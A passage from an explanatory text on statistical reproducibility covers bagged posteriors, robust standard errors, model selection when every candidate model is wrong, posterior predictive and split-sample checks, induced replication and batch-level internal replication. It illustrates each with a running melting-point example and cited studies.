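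Huggins and Miller illustrate this with the numbers of case B. The 95% interval extends 0.196 on either side of the estimate, but the estimate's real standard deviation is 0.5, so the interval contains the true value only 30.5% of the time. Two intervals overlap if their estimates differ by less than 2 × 0.196, or 0.392. The difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5, or 0.707, so they overlap about 42% of the time. In their plot of posteriors from six simulated datasets, five 95% intervals miss the true value, and many pairs of posteriors hardly overlap.

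The criterion can only rule methods out, because a bad method can also pass. Huggins and Miller point out that a method that always reported the same interval, whatever the data, would pass. The criterion is also lenient toward ordinary intervals. If the model is right, two normal intervals from equally large datasets overlap 99.4% of the time, far above the bound of 90.25%. The standard error could be 40% too small, which cuts the real coverage to about 76%, before the overlap probability fell to that bound.

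### Averaging posteriors over bootstrap datasets

Huggins and Miller propose a repair called the *bagged posterior*, or BayesBag. The analyst draws perhaps 50 or 100 bootstrap datasets from the original, computes the usual posterior for each, and averages the resulting distributions. The idea came from research on evolutionary trees in the early 2000s, and Peter Bühlmann named it in 2014.

The variance of the bagged posterior is the sum of two parts. The first is the average variance of the individual posteriors, which represents uncertainty under the model. The second is the variance of their centers across bootstrap datasets, which represents sampling variation estimated from the data. In case B, the first part is 0.1² = 0.01 and the second is about 0.5² = 0.25. The total is 0.26, which gives a standard deviation of 0.51 and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 1.0. This interval contains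 the true value about 95% of the time, and the overlap probability rises from 42% to 99.5%.

If the model is right, however, the two parts measure the same variation and the method counts it twice. In case A, the bagged posterior has a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.1. The analyst can correct for this by making each bootstrap dataset twice as large as the original, which halves the variance. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, derive a formula for the best size from the ratio of the two variances. For 100 readings, the formula gives a size of 200 in case A and 104 in case B. A recommended size well below twice the original is therefore also a warning that the posterior is too narrow. For routine use, they suggest keeping the original size, which never gives overconfident results in large samples and at worst doubles the variance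 when the model is right.

Case B doesn't need this machinery, because an analyst who estimated the standard deviation from the readings, as textbooks advise, would get about 5 and a standard error of about 0.5. In harder cases, the intervals are too narrow even when the analyst estimates the scatter. Huggins and Miller simulated one such case by fitting a linear model to an outcome that depended on the cubes of the predictors. Such a model fits worst at extreme values of the predictors, where observations have the most influence on the slope, so a single figure for the scatter understates how much the slope varies. The standard posterior fell below the overlap bound often or always, depending on the level of the interval, while the bagged posterior never did.

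The problem can become much worse when a model has many parameters. Huggins and Miller prove this for a model that estimates many averages at once and assumes the measurements are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Suppose each observation consists of 100 measurements that do have a variance of 1, but every pair has a correlation of 0.5. For any single average, the overlap probability is 99.4%, as it should be. For the mean of all 100 averages, it is only about 30%, because the shared variation doesn't average out. Collecting more observations doesn't change this figure, and taking more measurements per observation lowers it. For the bagged posterior, with bootstrap datasets as large as the original, the overlap probability has a lower bound that approaches 95% as the number of observations grows, however many averages the model estimates.

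They also tried the method on real data from 1,994 communities in the United States. They predicted violent crimes per 100,000 people from 100 characteristics of each community, such as rents and the number of police officers per head. They set aside a fifth of the communities as test cases, split the rest at random into two halves, computed a posterior from each half, and checked whether the two posteriors gave overlapping intervals for the test cases. They did this 50 times. At the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, the overlap rate for the standard posterior fell below the bound in the vast majority of splits, while the rate for the bagged posterior stayed above it in all of them.

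The bagged posterior also predicted better. Its average log score, a standard measure of probabilistic predictions, was −4.3, compared with −5.4 for the standard posterior, so it typically assigned about three times as much probability to the actual outcome. Some conclusions also changed. The standard posterior for the coefficient of upper-quartile rent lay below zero, whereas the bagged one had a sharp peak at zero.

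The cause is probably the Poisson model, which forces the variance of a count to equal its mean. If crime rates vary more than the model allows, the standard posterior is too narrow for the same reason as in case B. Because the test splits a single sample, it covers a new random draw of communities but not another year or country.

### The robust standard error

Outside Bayesian statistics, the most common repair is the *robust* standard error, also called the sandwich estimator. Of the articles with some type of regression in the *American Political Science Review* between 2009 and 2012, 66% reported robust standard errors (King and Roberts, 2015, *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*).

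The classical formula for a regression line assumes that the data scatter equally around the line everywhere, so it pools all the squared deviations into one variance. The robust formula keeps each observation's squared deviation separate and weights it by that observation's influence on the estimate. In general, the robust formula places a term for the variation in the data (the filling) between two copies of the variance according to the model (the bread). For a single reading in case B, the bread is 1 and the filling is 25, so the robust variance is 1 × 25 × 1 = 25. Dividing by 100 readings and taking the square root gives the correct standard error, 0.5. When the model is right, the filling cancels one slice of bread, and the robust and classical standard errors agree in large samples.

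King and Roberts argue that when classical and robust standard errors disagree, researchers are wrong to simply report the robust one, as most do. The disagreement shows that part of the model is wrong, and they ask why readers should then trust the parts that nobody has checked. They add that robust standard errors help with only some quantities. A regression of vote shares may give a sound coefficient, but the probability that a candidate wins depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, which the model still gets wrong. They advise researchers to treat a gap between the two standard errors as one of the "bright red flags" of misspecification, and to revise the model until the gap closes.

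They followed this advice on three published analyses:

| Topic | Coefficient | Classical standard error | Robust standard error | Result after revising the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population size and aid from multilateral donors | −3.13 | 0.37 | 0.72 | Aid favors larger countries, not smaller ones |
| Membership of the world trade system and foreign investment | 1.08 | 0.21 | 0.41 | No significant relationship |
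| Voting with the United States and conditions on IMF loans | −9.55 | 3.73 | 6.28 | A substantial effect, roughly as the original theory implied |

In the aid study, King and Roberts transformed the extremely skewed outcome to make it roughly normal. In the investment study, they replaced one straight time trend for all countries with a separate curved trend for each. In the loan study, they chose a distribution that allows more variation and sets a minimum of five conditions per loan. After these changes, their formal test no longer found a significant difference between the two kinds of standard error, except in some versions of the test for the investment study.

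David Freedman (2006) raised a more basic objection in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*. If the model is nearly right, the classical standard error is nearly right too, and the robust one adds little. If the model is badly wrong, the robust formula may measure the variance correctly, but the parameter is probably meaningless except as a description of the data. The formula also does not account for bias, which may be large.

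Case B is an exception to Freedman's argument. The model is wrong about the scatter by a factor of five, but its parameter is still the melting point, so the robust standard error is what the laboratory needs. His argument applies much better to the straight line through the squared doses. There, a robust standard error correctly shows how much the slope of 1 would vary if researchers repeated the study with doses between 0 and 1, but it does not indicate that doses between 1 and 2 would produce a slope of 3. So a correct standard error for the "wrong" quantity can still measure reproducibility, but only for repetitions that keep the same design and population.

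The aid study also supports Freedman. Switching to the robust standard error would not have led anyone to doubt the coefficient of −3.13, because it was still more than four standard errors from zero, and the conclusion changed only under a different model.

A gap between the robust and classical standard errors does not necessarily mean that the model is faulty. *A Note on "How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems"* (Aronow, 2016) gives a counterexample that compares the averages of two groups, one with 200 members and an outcome variance of 8, the other with 800 members and a variance of 2. The difference between the averages is an unbiased estimate, and its true standard error is √(8/200 + 2/800), or 0.206. In simulations, the robust standard error averages 0.206, while the classical one averages 0.141 because it pools the two variances. The gap is large and permanent,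 but nothing is wrong with the estimate. The only false assumption is that the groups have equal variances, which a researcher who planned to use the robust standard error never assumed.

Aronow says the aid and investment studies fall into this category because their authors didn't assume normal errors with equal variances. King and Roberts acknowledge in a footnote that their comparison doesn't apply to researchers who do without a full model, but Aronow considers this limit too important for a footnote. He also warns that revising a model until it fits the data and then computing a standard error as if that model had been chosen in advance leads to overconfidence.

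Aronow is right that a gap does not by itself discredit an estimate. It shows that at least one assumption behind the classical formula is false, but the estimate may not depend on that assumption. Researchers who worry that a straight line is the wrong shape can test for curvature directly, as he suggests. King and Roberts have a stronger case when the analyst needs the full model, for instance to predict individual outcomes. Andrew Gelman, in *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), would instead build the variation of interest, such as the differences between polls and election results, into the model and derive the uncertainty from that.

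### Choosing between wrong models

Revising a model means choosing among alternatives, and often all of them are wrong. Bayesian analysts can compute a posterior probability for each candidate. If one candidate is true, its probability approaches 1 as the dataset grows. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied what happens when every candidate is wrong.

A fair coin provides a simple example. Suppose the analyst considers only two models, with chances of heads of 0.4 and 0.6, and gives them equal probability at the start. Both models are equally wrong, but a small excess of heads or tails can make the analyst almost certain of one of them. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the second model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If 1,000 tosses produce 506 heads and 494 tails, the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which gives the second model a posterior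 probability of over 99%.

Results like this are typical. With 1,000 tosses, one model or the other gets a probability above 99% in about 73% of datasets. With a million tosses, this happens in about 99% of datasets. Chance determines which model it is, so two independent datasets give near-certainty to opposite models about 26% of the time with 1,000 tosses each, and about 49% of the time with a million each.

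This can happen even when one model is slightly better than the other. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". If the choice is between 0.42 and 0.6, the first model is less wrong and gets nearly all the probability once there are enough tosses. But with 1,000 tosses, the worse model gets a probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of such an error is above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

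They suggest this may be a major reason for the very high probabilities that biologists get for evolutionary trees. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, which used 739 positions of DNA from five species of great apes, gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999. That tree was biologically reasonable, but in other studies the same data have strongly supported conflicting trees under different models of evolution.

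Bagging makes these probabilities less extreme. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that for two equally wrong models, the bagged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 in large samples, if the bootstrap datasets are as large as the original. Near-certainty becomes rare, but a single dataset can still favor either model, as with the bootstrap proportions that Hillis and Bull examined. With much smaller bootstrap datasets, the probability approaches one half. As a compromise, Huggins and Miller recommend setting the bootstrap dataset size to the original sample size raised to the power 0.95, or about 700 draws from 1,000 observations.

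In other problems, more data can make the choice of model worse. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated data with varying scatter and fitted models that assumed constant scatter. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted toward worse models with more parameters.

In the coin example, at least, the analyst could have noticed the problem. If the chance of heads were 0.6, a result of 506 heads would be six standard deviations below the expected 600. The posterior probabilities don't show this poor fit because they only measure how plausible each candidate is relative to the others.

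### Errors that leave the scatter unchanged

All these repairs take their information from how the observations vary within the dataset, so they work in case B but find nothing in case C, where the error lies in each laboratory's offset:

| Standard error or posterior standard deviation | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bootstrap or robust formula | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
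| Bagged posterior | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Actual standard deviation of estimates across laboratories | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

The bagged posterior is slightly wider in case C only because it counts the sampling variation twice, as in case A. Its 95% intervals contain the true melting point about 41% of the time, and intervals from two laboratories overlap about 56% of the time, far below the bound of 90.25%. There are also no warning signs, since the classical and robust standard errors agree and the formula for the best bootstrap size gives 200, as it would for a correct model. King and Roberts accept that their test has this limit. For example, an omitted variable that doesn't affect the scatter can cause bias that no robust standard error can detect.

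In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) show how to divide a model's error into a detectable and an undetectable part. They assume unlimited data to set sampling error aside. Suppose three thermometers of different makes measure the melting point of the same compound, and their average readings settle at 80.2, 80.5 and 80.8 degrees. A model in which no thermometer has an offset must be wrong, and its best-fitting melting point is 80.5. The disagreement among the thermometers is the detectable part of the error. The undetectable part is any offset that all three share, which would shift the estimate by its full amount without changing the disagreement.

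The analyst can draw conclusions about the undetectable part of the error only by assuming that it is related to the detectable part. Andrews and colleagues assume that the error is equally likely to point in any direction, so a shared offset is no more likely than an equally large pattern of disagreement. From this they derive an interval that widens as the model fits worse. For the three thermometers, the interval is 80.5 plus or minus 0.75 degrees, and its width comes entirely from their disagreement. With only one thermometer there is no disagreement, so the formula gives no interval.

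## Can checks on a fitted model reveal the failure in advance?

The coin-tossing analyst could have spotted the bad model by comparing the 506 heads with the 600 it predicted. An analyst can check a fitted model in a similar way, by simulating data from it and seeing whether they resemble the observed data. If such checks could find every fault that makes a standard error too small, an analyst could learn, without repeating the study, whether its result will reproduce.

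### Simulating the study again

The most common version is the *posterior predictive check*. The analyst first chooses a *statistic*, which is any number computed from a dataset, such as its average or its largest value. The check then has four steps:

1. Draw a value for each unknown parameter from the posterior distribution.
2. Simulate a dataset of the original size from the model with those values.
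3. Compute the statistic for the simulated dataset and compare it with the observed value.
4. Repeat this, perhaps 1,000 times, and record how often the simulated value is at least as large as the observed one.

That proportion is the posterior predictive *p*-value. A value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like those observed in the respect that the statistic measures. The procedure resembles a parametric bootstrap, except that the parameters vary between simulated datasets to reflect the uncertainty about them.

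*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) describes the simulated data as what would appear if the experiment "were replicated tomorrow" with the same model and the same unknown parameter values. The check uses these simulated replications differently than a standard error does, by comparing them with the one real dataset the analyst has.

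An older form, the *prior predictive check*, draws the parameters from the prior instead of the posterior. George Box popularized it in 1980. Gelman and colleagues compare the two forms on 100 observations from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The observations average 5.1, and the largest is 8.1. When they simulated 1,000 datasets from the posterior, 149 had a maximum above 8.1, so the observed maximum is not surprising. But if the prior allows any mean between −100,000 and 100,000, which is a common way to express ignorance, most datasets simulated from it have values in the tens of thousands, and a maximum of 8.1 looks far too small. The prior check has found a fault in the prior that has no effect on the conclusions.

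Irwin Guttman proposed using the posterior in 1967. In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, Rubin (1984) formally defined the method in Bayesian terms while arguing that Bayesians need more tools than a prior and Bayes's theorem. Prior predictive checks are still used to examine the prior itself. The manual for the modelling software Stan, *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, recommends them for finding priors that are too strong, too weak or poorly shaped.

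Gelman came to posterior predictive checks while trying to reconstruct an image from a brain scan. Detectors around a patient's head had counted gamma rays in 22,464 bins. A standard measure of misfit, the sum of squared standardized deviations, was about 30,000. Chance alone would almost never push it above 23,000, so the model was clearly wrong. But if a better model had reduced the figure to 22,000 or 20,000, Gelman could not have used a textbook distribution to tell whether it was still too high, because nobody knew how many free parameters to count for an image that can't be negative. As he recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), he thought of averaging over the posterior to get a distribution for comparison, and Rubin, his thesis advisor, recognized this as a form of his own check. The 1996 paper, which several journals had rejected, extended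 the method to measures of misfit that depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data.

### The check on cases A, B and C

In all three cases, the melting-point laboratory's model fixes the standard deviation of a reading at 1 degree. With a flat prior, the posterior is centered on the observed average.

Suppose the analyst uses the standard deviation of the readings as the statistic. Nearly all the simulated datasets have a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.2. In case B the observed value is about 5, so the *p*-value is 0 and the model fails the check. In cases A and C the observed value is about 1, and it falls outside the central 95% of the simulated values in 5% of datasets, as it should if the model is right.

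Now suppose the analyst uses the average. The simulated averages follow a normal curve centered on the observed average, so half of them are larger. The *p*-value is therefore 0.5 in cases A, B and C, as it would be for any other 100 numbers.

No test statistic can reveal the offset in case C, because the offset changes the readings exactly as a different melting point would. A check that raises a false alarm in 5% of datasets when the model is right, whatever the melting point, also raises an alarm in 5% of datasets in case C.

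A prior predictive check can detect a laboratory's offset if the prior is informative. Suppose earlier work puts the melting point at 80.0 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 100 readings should then lie within 0.44 degrees of 80.0 about 95% of the time. If the earlier figure is exactly right, a laboratory with an offset of 0.5 degrees fails this check about 73% of the time. But the evidence comes from the earlier work, not from the 100 readings, and a failed check doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

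### Using the data twice

The *p*-value of 0.5 in case B is an extreme example of a general weakness. The analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it, and the fit pulls the simulated data toward the observed data. *P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) calls this an apparent "double use" of the data.

One of their examples, which they take from Meng, shows how it works. The model is a normal curve with a mean of zero and an unknown standard deviation, and the statistic is the size of the average. Suppose a laboratory compares its thermometer with a reference instrument four times and finds differences of 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1 degrees. The mean is plainly not zero, but the model allows no other value, so fitting it to these differences gives a standard deviation of about 10. Under the fitted model, the average of four differences has a standard deviation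 of 5, so the observed average of 10 is only two standard deviations from zero. The *p*-value is 4.6% if the analyst simulates from the best-fitting standard deviation, and about 12% if the analyst draws the standard deviation from the posterior. With four observations, neither *p*-value can go any lower, however far the differences are from zero.

How much this matters depends on the statistic. If the statistic varies in step with the fitted parameters, as the average does here, the *p*-value stays at 0.5. If it is independent of them, as the standard deviation of the readings is in the melting-point model, the *p*-value is *calibrated*, meaning that when the model is right, it falls below 0.05 in 5% of datasets, below 0.10 in 10%, and so on. Most statistics lie between these cases, and their *p*-values cluster around 0.5. An analyst who rejects models at the 5% level then usually rejects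 correct models less than 5% of the time, but also misses more of the wrong ones. Bayarri and Berger point out that such caution may be welcome in a formal test, but in a model check it often leaves the analyst without warning.

However, the checks can reject correct models too often. Meng proved in 1994 that the false alarm rate, averaged over the prior, is at most twice the nominal rate. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows that this limit can be reached in practice, so a check at the 5% level may reject as many as 10% of correct models.

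Bayarri and Berger's main remedy is the *partial posterior predictive* *p*-value. Before simulating, the analyst removes the statistic's contribution to the posterior and infers the parameters only from the rest of the data. For the four thermometer differences, the standard deviation then depends only on how much the differences vary among themselves, which is less than 0.1 degrees. This gives the ordinary *t*-test, with a *p*-value below one in a million. The method requires a new and sometimes difficult calculation for each statistic. It also fails for the average of the melting-point readings, because the rest of the data contain no information about the melting point and the analyst has only the prior.

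James Robins, Aad van der Vaart and Valérie Ventura suggested another remedy in 2000. The analyst treats the posterior predictive *p*-value as a statistic, computes it for many datasets simulated from the fitted model, and sees where the observed *p*-value lies among them. This corrects the rate of false alarms, but it doesn't necessarily make the check better at detecting wrong models. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, demonstrate this with a normal model and data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the sample average doesn't converge as data accumulate. With the average as the statistic, the original *p*-value is close to 0.5 for both normal and Cauchy data. After recalibration, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for both. In their derivation, the recalibrated value varies only because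 of random error in the simulation, so it contains no information about the fit.

### Are the checks meant to be tests?

Gelman and his co-authors don't regard the lack of calibration as a defect. They prefer the word "assessment" to "testing" because they assume that every model is wrong and want to know whether it fits in the respects that matter for the problem. In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, Gelman (2013) defends the *p*-value that stays near 0.5. He takes a single observation from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and gives the mean a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 100. If the observation is 500, the posterior predictive *p*-value is 0.486. A *p*-value recalibrated against the prior is 0.0000003, because 500 is five standard deviations from what the prior predicts. The posterior still has a sensible mean of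 about 500 and a standard deviation of 1, so the recalibrated value would have led the analyst to reject a model that gives a good answer.

His other example counts against the check. Of 1,000 observations, 990 are missing, and the analyst fills them in by simulating from the model, then uses the skewness of the completed dataset as the test statistic. Even if the ten real observations are clearly skewed, the model will almost always pass, because 99% of the data came from the model itself. Gelman considers the recalibrated value much closer to what an analyst would want in this case. He concludes that the relevance of a *p*-value depends on the application, and admits that this may seem unsatisfactory.

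A numerical example from the 1996 paper illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a linear model with 200 parameters fits 250 data points, and the misfit at the best-fitting parameters is 80. Under the classical test, the expected misfit is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so 80 is three standard deviations too high. If the analyst instead measures misfit at parameter values drawn from the posterior, the comparison has a standard deviation of 30, and the same data are only one standard deviation from what the model predicts. Gelman and colleagues reply that an excess of 30 is large relative to 50 but small for a dataset of 250 points, and may not harm any practical conclusion.

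David Draper, in a comment published with Gelman and colleagues' paper, asked how an analyst can know when a *p*-value is small enough to matter. Gelman and colleagues had modelled death rates among insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the rate rises ever more steeply with age. Two measures of misfit gave *p*-values of 10% and 6.3%, and the fit was worst at the oldest ages, where the observed death rate stopped rising. Draper pointed out that this misfit would make the model unusable for some purposes but wouldn't matter for others, and that a *p*-value can't show which purposes those are. He also argued that choosing a statistic means having an alternative to the model in mind. For example, an analyst would look closely at deaths at age 64 only if they suspected that the rate might not keep rising.

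Gelman's defence holds for the estimate but not for its standard error. He reads a *p*-value of 0.5 for the average as meaning that tomorrow's average is equally likely to be above or below today's, which is correct in case B. But the model also implies that the two averages will differ by about 0.14 degrees, when the actual difference will be about 0.7. Whether the result reproduces within its stated uncertainty depends on the accuracy of that prediction, and a check on the average of all 100 readings can't test it, because the laboratory has only one such average.

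### Holding back part of the data

One way to avoid the double use is to fit the model to some of the data and check it on the rest, as in cross-validation. Moran and colleagues call this a *holdout predictive check*. The analyst splits the data at random, computes the posterior from one part, simulates new datasets from it, and compares the statistic for the simulated datasets with its value in the part held back. Li and Huggins (2022) independently developed the same method in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*.

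Both papers prove that the resulting *p*-values are calibrated in large samples if the statistic approximately follows a normal curve, as averages usually do. The check also detects the Cauchy data that the other methods miss, because the averages of the two parts differ far more than the normal model allows. With enough data, the check rejects the model almost every time.

Moran and colleagues also tried the check on models that overfit. They simulated 50 observations of an outcome with 100 predictors and fitted regressions with priors that allowed small, moderate or very large coefficients. With the loosest priors, the model fitted the noise in the observations and estimated the coefficients badly. The holdout check rejected these models, but the ordinary posterior predictive check never did, even after recalibration. The two checks differed in the same way on a model that sorts the words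 of *New York Times* articles into topics.

In case B, the laboratory could fit the model to 50 readings and use it to predict the average of the other 50. Under the model, each average has a variance of 1/50, so the difference between them has a variance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A check at the 5% level rejects the model if the averages differ by more than 1.96 × 0.2, or 0.392 degrees. The readings' actual variance is 25, so the difference has a variance of 25/50 + 25/50 = 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the check rejects the model about 70% of the time.

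More readings don't improve the detection rate. With 10,000 readings, the predicted standard deviation falls to 0.02 and the real one to 0.1, still five times as large. Li and Huggins prove that in this example the detection rate depends only on the ratio of the real standard deviation to the assumed one. If the assumed standard deviation is too large instead of too small, the two averages agree better than the model predicts, and the check almost never detects the error.

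To get past this limit, they propose the *divided* split predictive check. The analyst divides the data into many small sets, runs the half-and-half check on each, and tests whether the *p*-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their rule of thumb gives 91 sets for 10,000 readings. In case B, about 63 of the 91 *p*-values would be significant at the 5% level, compared with four or five if the model were right. The chance of detecting a wrong model of this kind approaches 100% as the dataset grows.

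Li and Huggins compared the methods on counts with an average of 2 and a variance of 402. They used a Poisson model, which allowed a variance of only about 2. With the average as the statistic, the posterior predictive check almost never rejected the model, the single split rejected it about 90% of the time at every sample size, and the divided check's rejection rate approached 100%. When they used the average of the squared counts, all three methods detected the problem in large samples.

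So choosing a good statistic can help as much as using a better method. The ordinary check on the standard deviation detects case B essentially every time, using all 100 readings without splitting them. Holding data back makes the analyst less dependent on picking the right statistic, but each part then contains fewer observations, and the result varies somewhat with the split.

In case C, neither form of splitting reveals the offset. Both halves of the data come from the same thermometer, so any offset, even one of 50 degrees, cancels when the analyst compares them. Their averages differ by about 0.2 degrees, as the model predicts, and the check raises an alarm 5% of the time.

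### Replications from the structure of the model

Holding data back reflects a common view, popularized by the philosopher Karl Popper, that a model should be judged by how well it predicts observations outside the sample. Battey and Reid (2026), in *Induced replication and the assessment of models*, argue that a model's structure often allows a stringent test within the sample. They look for a transformation of the data that, if the model were right, would turn observations with different distributions into replications of one another. If the transformed values don't behave like replications, the model is wrong. They compare this reasoning to a proof by contradiction.

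In the main example, patients come in matched pairs, one treated and one untreated, and the outcome is the time until some event. In the model, each untreated patient's time follows an exponential distribution, in which the event occurs at a constant rate γ that may differ from pair to pair. Treatment multiplies the rate by the same factor ψ in all pairs. The dataset as it stands contains no replications, because each new pair adds another unknown γ. A pair of frail patients might have times of a few weeks and a pair of robust ones several years.

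Dividing the treated patient's time by the untreated patient's cancels γ, because both times are inversely proportional to it. Under the model, the probability that the ratio is less than *z* is ψ*z*/(1 + ψ*z*) in every pair, and the ratios are replications of one another.

If treatment halves the rate, ψ is 0.5 and the formula gives a probability of 1/4 for a ratio below 2/3, 1/2 for a ratio below 2 and 3/4 for a ratio below 6. Among 100 pairs, the analyst should therefore find about 25 ratios in each of the four ranges. If the event rate actually rises in proportion to the time elapsed (a Weibull distribution with a shape of 2) and the median ratio is still 2, the expected numbers are 10, 40, 40 and 10, which clearly do not fit the model.

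| Ratio of treated to untreated time | Expected pairs if the model is right | Expected pairs if the risk grows with time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 25 | 10 |
| 2/3 to 2 | 25 | 40 |
| 2 to 6 | 25 | 40 |
| Above 6 | 25 | 10 |

The analyst estimates ψ from the ratios, converts each ratio into its probability under the model, and combines these probabilities with Fisher's method for pooling *p*-values. The analyst does not have to estimate γ for any pair or set data aside. Battey and Reid argue that sample splitting always loses some of the information about whether the model is right, because part of the data is used for estimation, while their approach keeps all or nearly all of that information.

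They also simulated a model of repeated health events, in which each person has their own underlying rate and all rates change exponentially with time. When the model was correct, a test at the 5% level rejected it in no more than 5% of runs. When the rates instead grew as time to the power 0.2, the test rejected the model in 98% of runs, with only 25 people in each run.

Battey and Reid note that for each model there may be a set of wrong models that give the transformed values the same distribution, and the approach cannot detect these at any sample size. In the matched-pair example, they would include any other pattern of times that produced the same distribution of ratios.

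Applying the method to the melting-point readings means taking them in successive pairs and subtracting one from the other. The unknown melting point cancels, leaving 50 differences that should follow a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1.41. In case B their standard deviation is about 7.1, so the model fails the check. In case C the subtraction removes the offset along with the melting point, so the model passes. The check has the same limitation with the matched pairs. If the treatment works better at one clinic than elsewhere, so that ψ is 0.4 there and 0.5 on average, the clinic's ratios fit the model perfectly with ψ at 0.4.

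Prediction outside the sample can therefore mean predicting readings that the analyst set aside or predicting another laboratory's results. Predicting the set-aside readings tests the model under the conditions of one study, and Battey and Reid show that such a test often doesn't require setting data aside. Predicting another laboratory's results is a harder test, and no rearrangement of the original laboratory's data can replace it.

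### What a failure and a pass justify

The table shows how often each check raises an alarm at the 5% level:

| Check | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive, standard deviation | 5% | Almost 100% | 5% |
| Posterior predictive, average | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, recalibrated | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half-and-half split, average | 5% | 70% | 5% |
| Differences between successive readings | 5% | Almost 100% | 5% |

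A failed check is good evidence that the model is wrong about the feature that the statistic measures. Whether the standard error is also wrong depends on how it is related to that feature. In case B the relation is direct, because the standard error is the assumed standard deviation divided by 10. But if the model is right except that the thermometer displays only whole degrees, the 100 readings take perhaps six or seven different values, while every simulated dataset contains 100 different ones. The model then completely fails a check on the number of distinct values. Yet the rounding increases the standard deviation of a reading only from 1 to about 1.04, and the interval for the melting point is still almost exactly right. Gelman similarly says that continuous models for data that take only a few values can estimate averages well but predict individual observations badly.

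A fitted model passes the check if the readings scatter as it predicts and show no trend or other pattern that it leaves out. A pass gives the analyst reason to trust the standard error as a guide to what the same laboratory would find with new readings. But it should not change anyone's opinion about the offset, because a pass is equally likely whether the offset is zero, half a degree or 50 degrees. In case C, the 95% interval contains the true melting point for about 30% of the laboratories that pass, the same share as for all laboratories.

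The same checks become more informative when the data come from several groups. Li and Huggins distinguish between holding back some observations from every group and holding back whole groups. With data from many laboratories, the analyst could fit a model without offsets to some of the laboratories and use it to predict the others. The predictions would miss by about half a degree, which would reveal the failure in case C.

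## What do batches, sites and repeat studies by the same team add?

In 1936 the statistician William Gosset, who published as "Student", reported an observation by his colleague Frank Yates about field trials of manure. Researchers often got a significant result, then repeated the trial in another field or year and got "an equally significant result in the opposite direction". Plots in one field share the same soil and weather, so researchers have to run the trial in several fields to see how the effect of manure varies between them.

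Lazic (2025), in *Internal Replication as a Tool for Evaluating Reproducibility in Preclinical Experiments*, quotes the remark and points out that many laboratory experiments already contain such repetitions. Researchers usually treat them as a nuisance.

### Six kinds of built-in repetition

Lazic uses "batch" for any group of animals or samples within an experiment that share a day, litter, site, instrument or cage. Each batch has to include both treated and untreated subjects, so that researchers can calculate the treatment effect separately in every batch. If they treat all the drugged animals on Monday and all the controls on Tuesday, they can't separate the drug's effect from the day's. Lazic sorts built-in repetitions by their timing and by how much the batches share:

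| Timing | Independent batches | Partly independent batches |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | A cell-culture experiment run three to five times | The same runs, but with shared stock cells or reagents |
| Overlapping | Two researchers at different institutions start a day apart | One researcher operates on half the mice on day 1 and the rest on day 2, and tests each half ten days later |
| At the same time | Several sites follow one protocol | Several litters in one experiment |

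If the effects vary more between batches than the within-batch scatter predicts, something the researchers don't control is influencing the result. Lazic adds that this doesn't make them incompetent, because nobody knows all the factors that affect a biological system. But other researchers need to know about the variation between batches, and the original team often removes it by rescaling each batch to its own controls.

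Taking readings in separate batches reveals errors that change between batches, but not errors that all the batches share. In case C, the melting-point laboratory's offset has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Suppose this combines an error of 0.4 in the thermometer itself with an error of 0.3 in its calibration, which the staff redo every morning (0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25). The laboratory now takes ten readings on each of ten days. An analyst who ignores the days still reports a standard error of about 0.1. An analyst who treats the ten daily averages as the data reports about 0.14, because those averages also vary with the calibration. Spreading the readings over ten days averages out most of the calibration error, but the thermometer's own error is the same every day, so estimates from different laboratories working this way would have a standard deviation of 0.42. The 95% interval calculated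 from the daily averages contains the true melting point only a little over half the time.

### A drug tested at three sites

Lazic demonstrates the method on an experiment at the Jackson Laboratory, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center. Researchers gave male mice either a control diet or the hormone 17α-estradiol from the age of nine months and recorded how long they lived. After exclusions for accidents, fights and technical errors, 438 mice remained. The hormone had no effect at the Jackson Laboratory and a large effect in Texas.

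An analysis of variance compares sources of variation by taking their ratio, *F*. Values well above 1 suggest a real difference.

| Question | Compared with | *F* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does average lifespan differ between sites? | Variation between mice | 21.2 | Below 0.001 |
| Does the drug's effect differ between sites? | Variation between mice | 3.8 | 0.024 |
| Does the drug change lifespan, on average? | Variation between mice | 9.4 | 0.002 |
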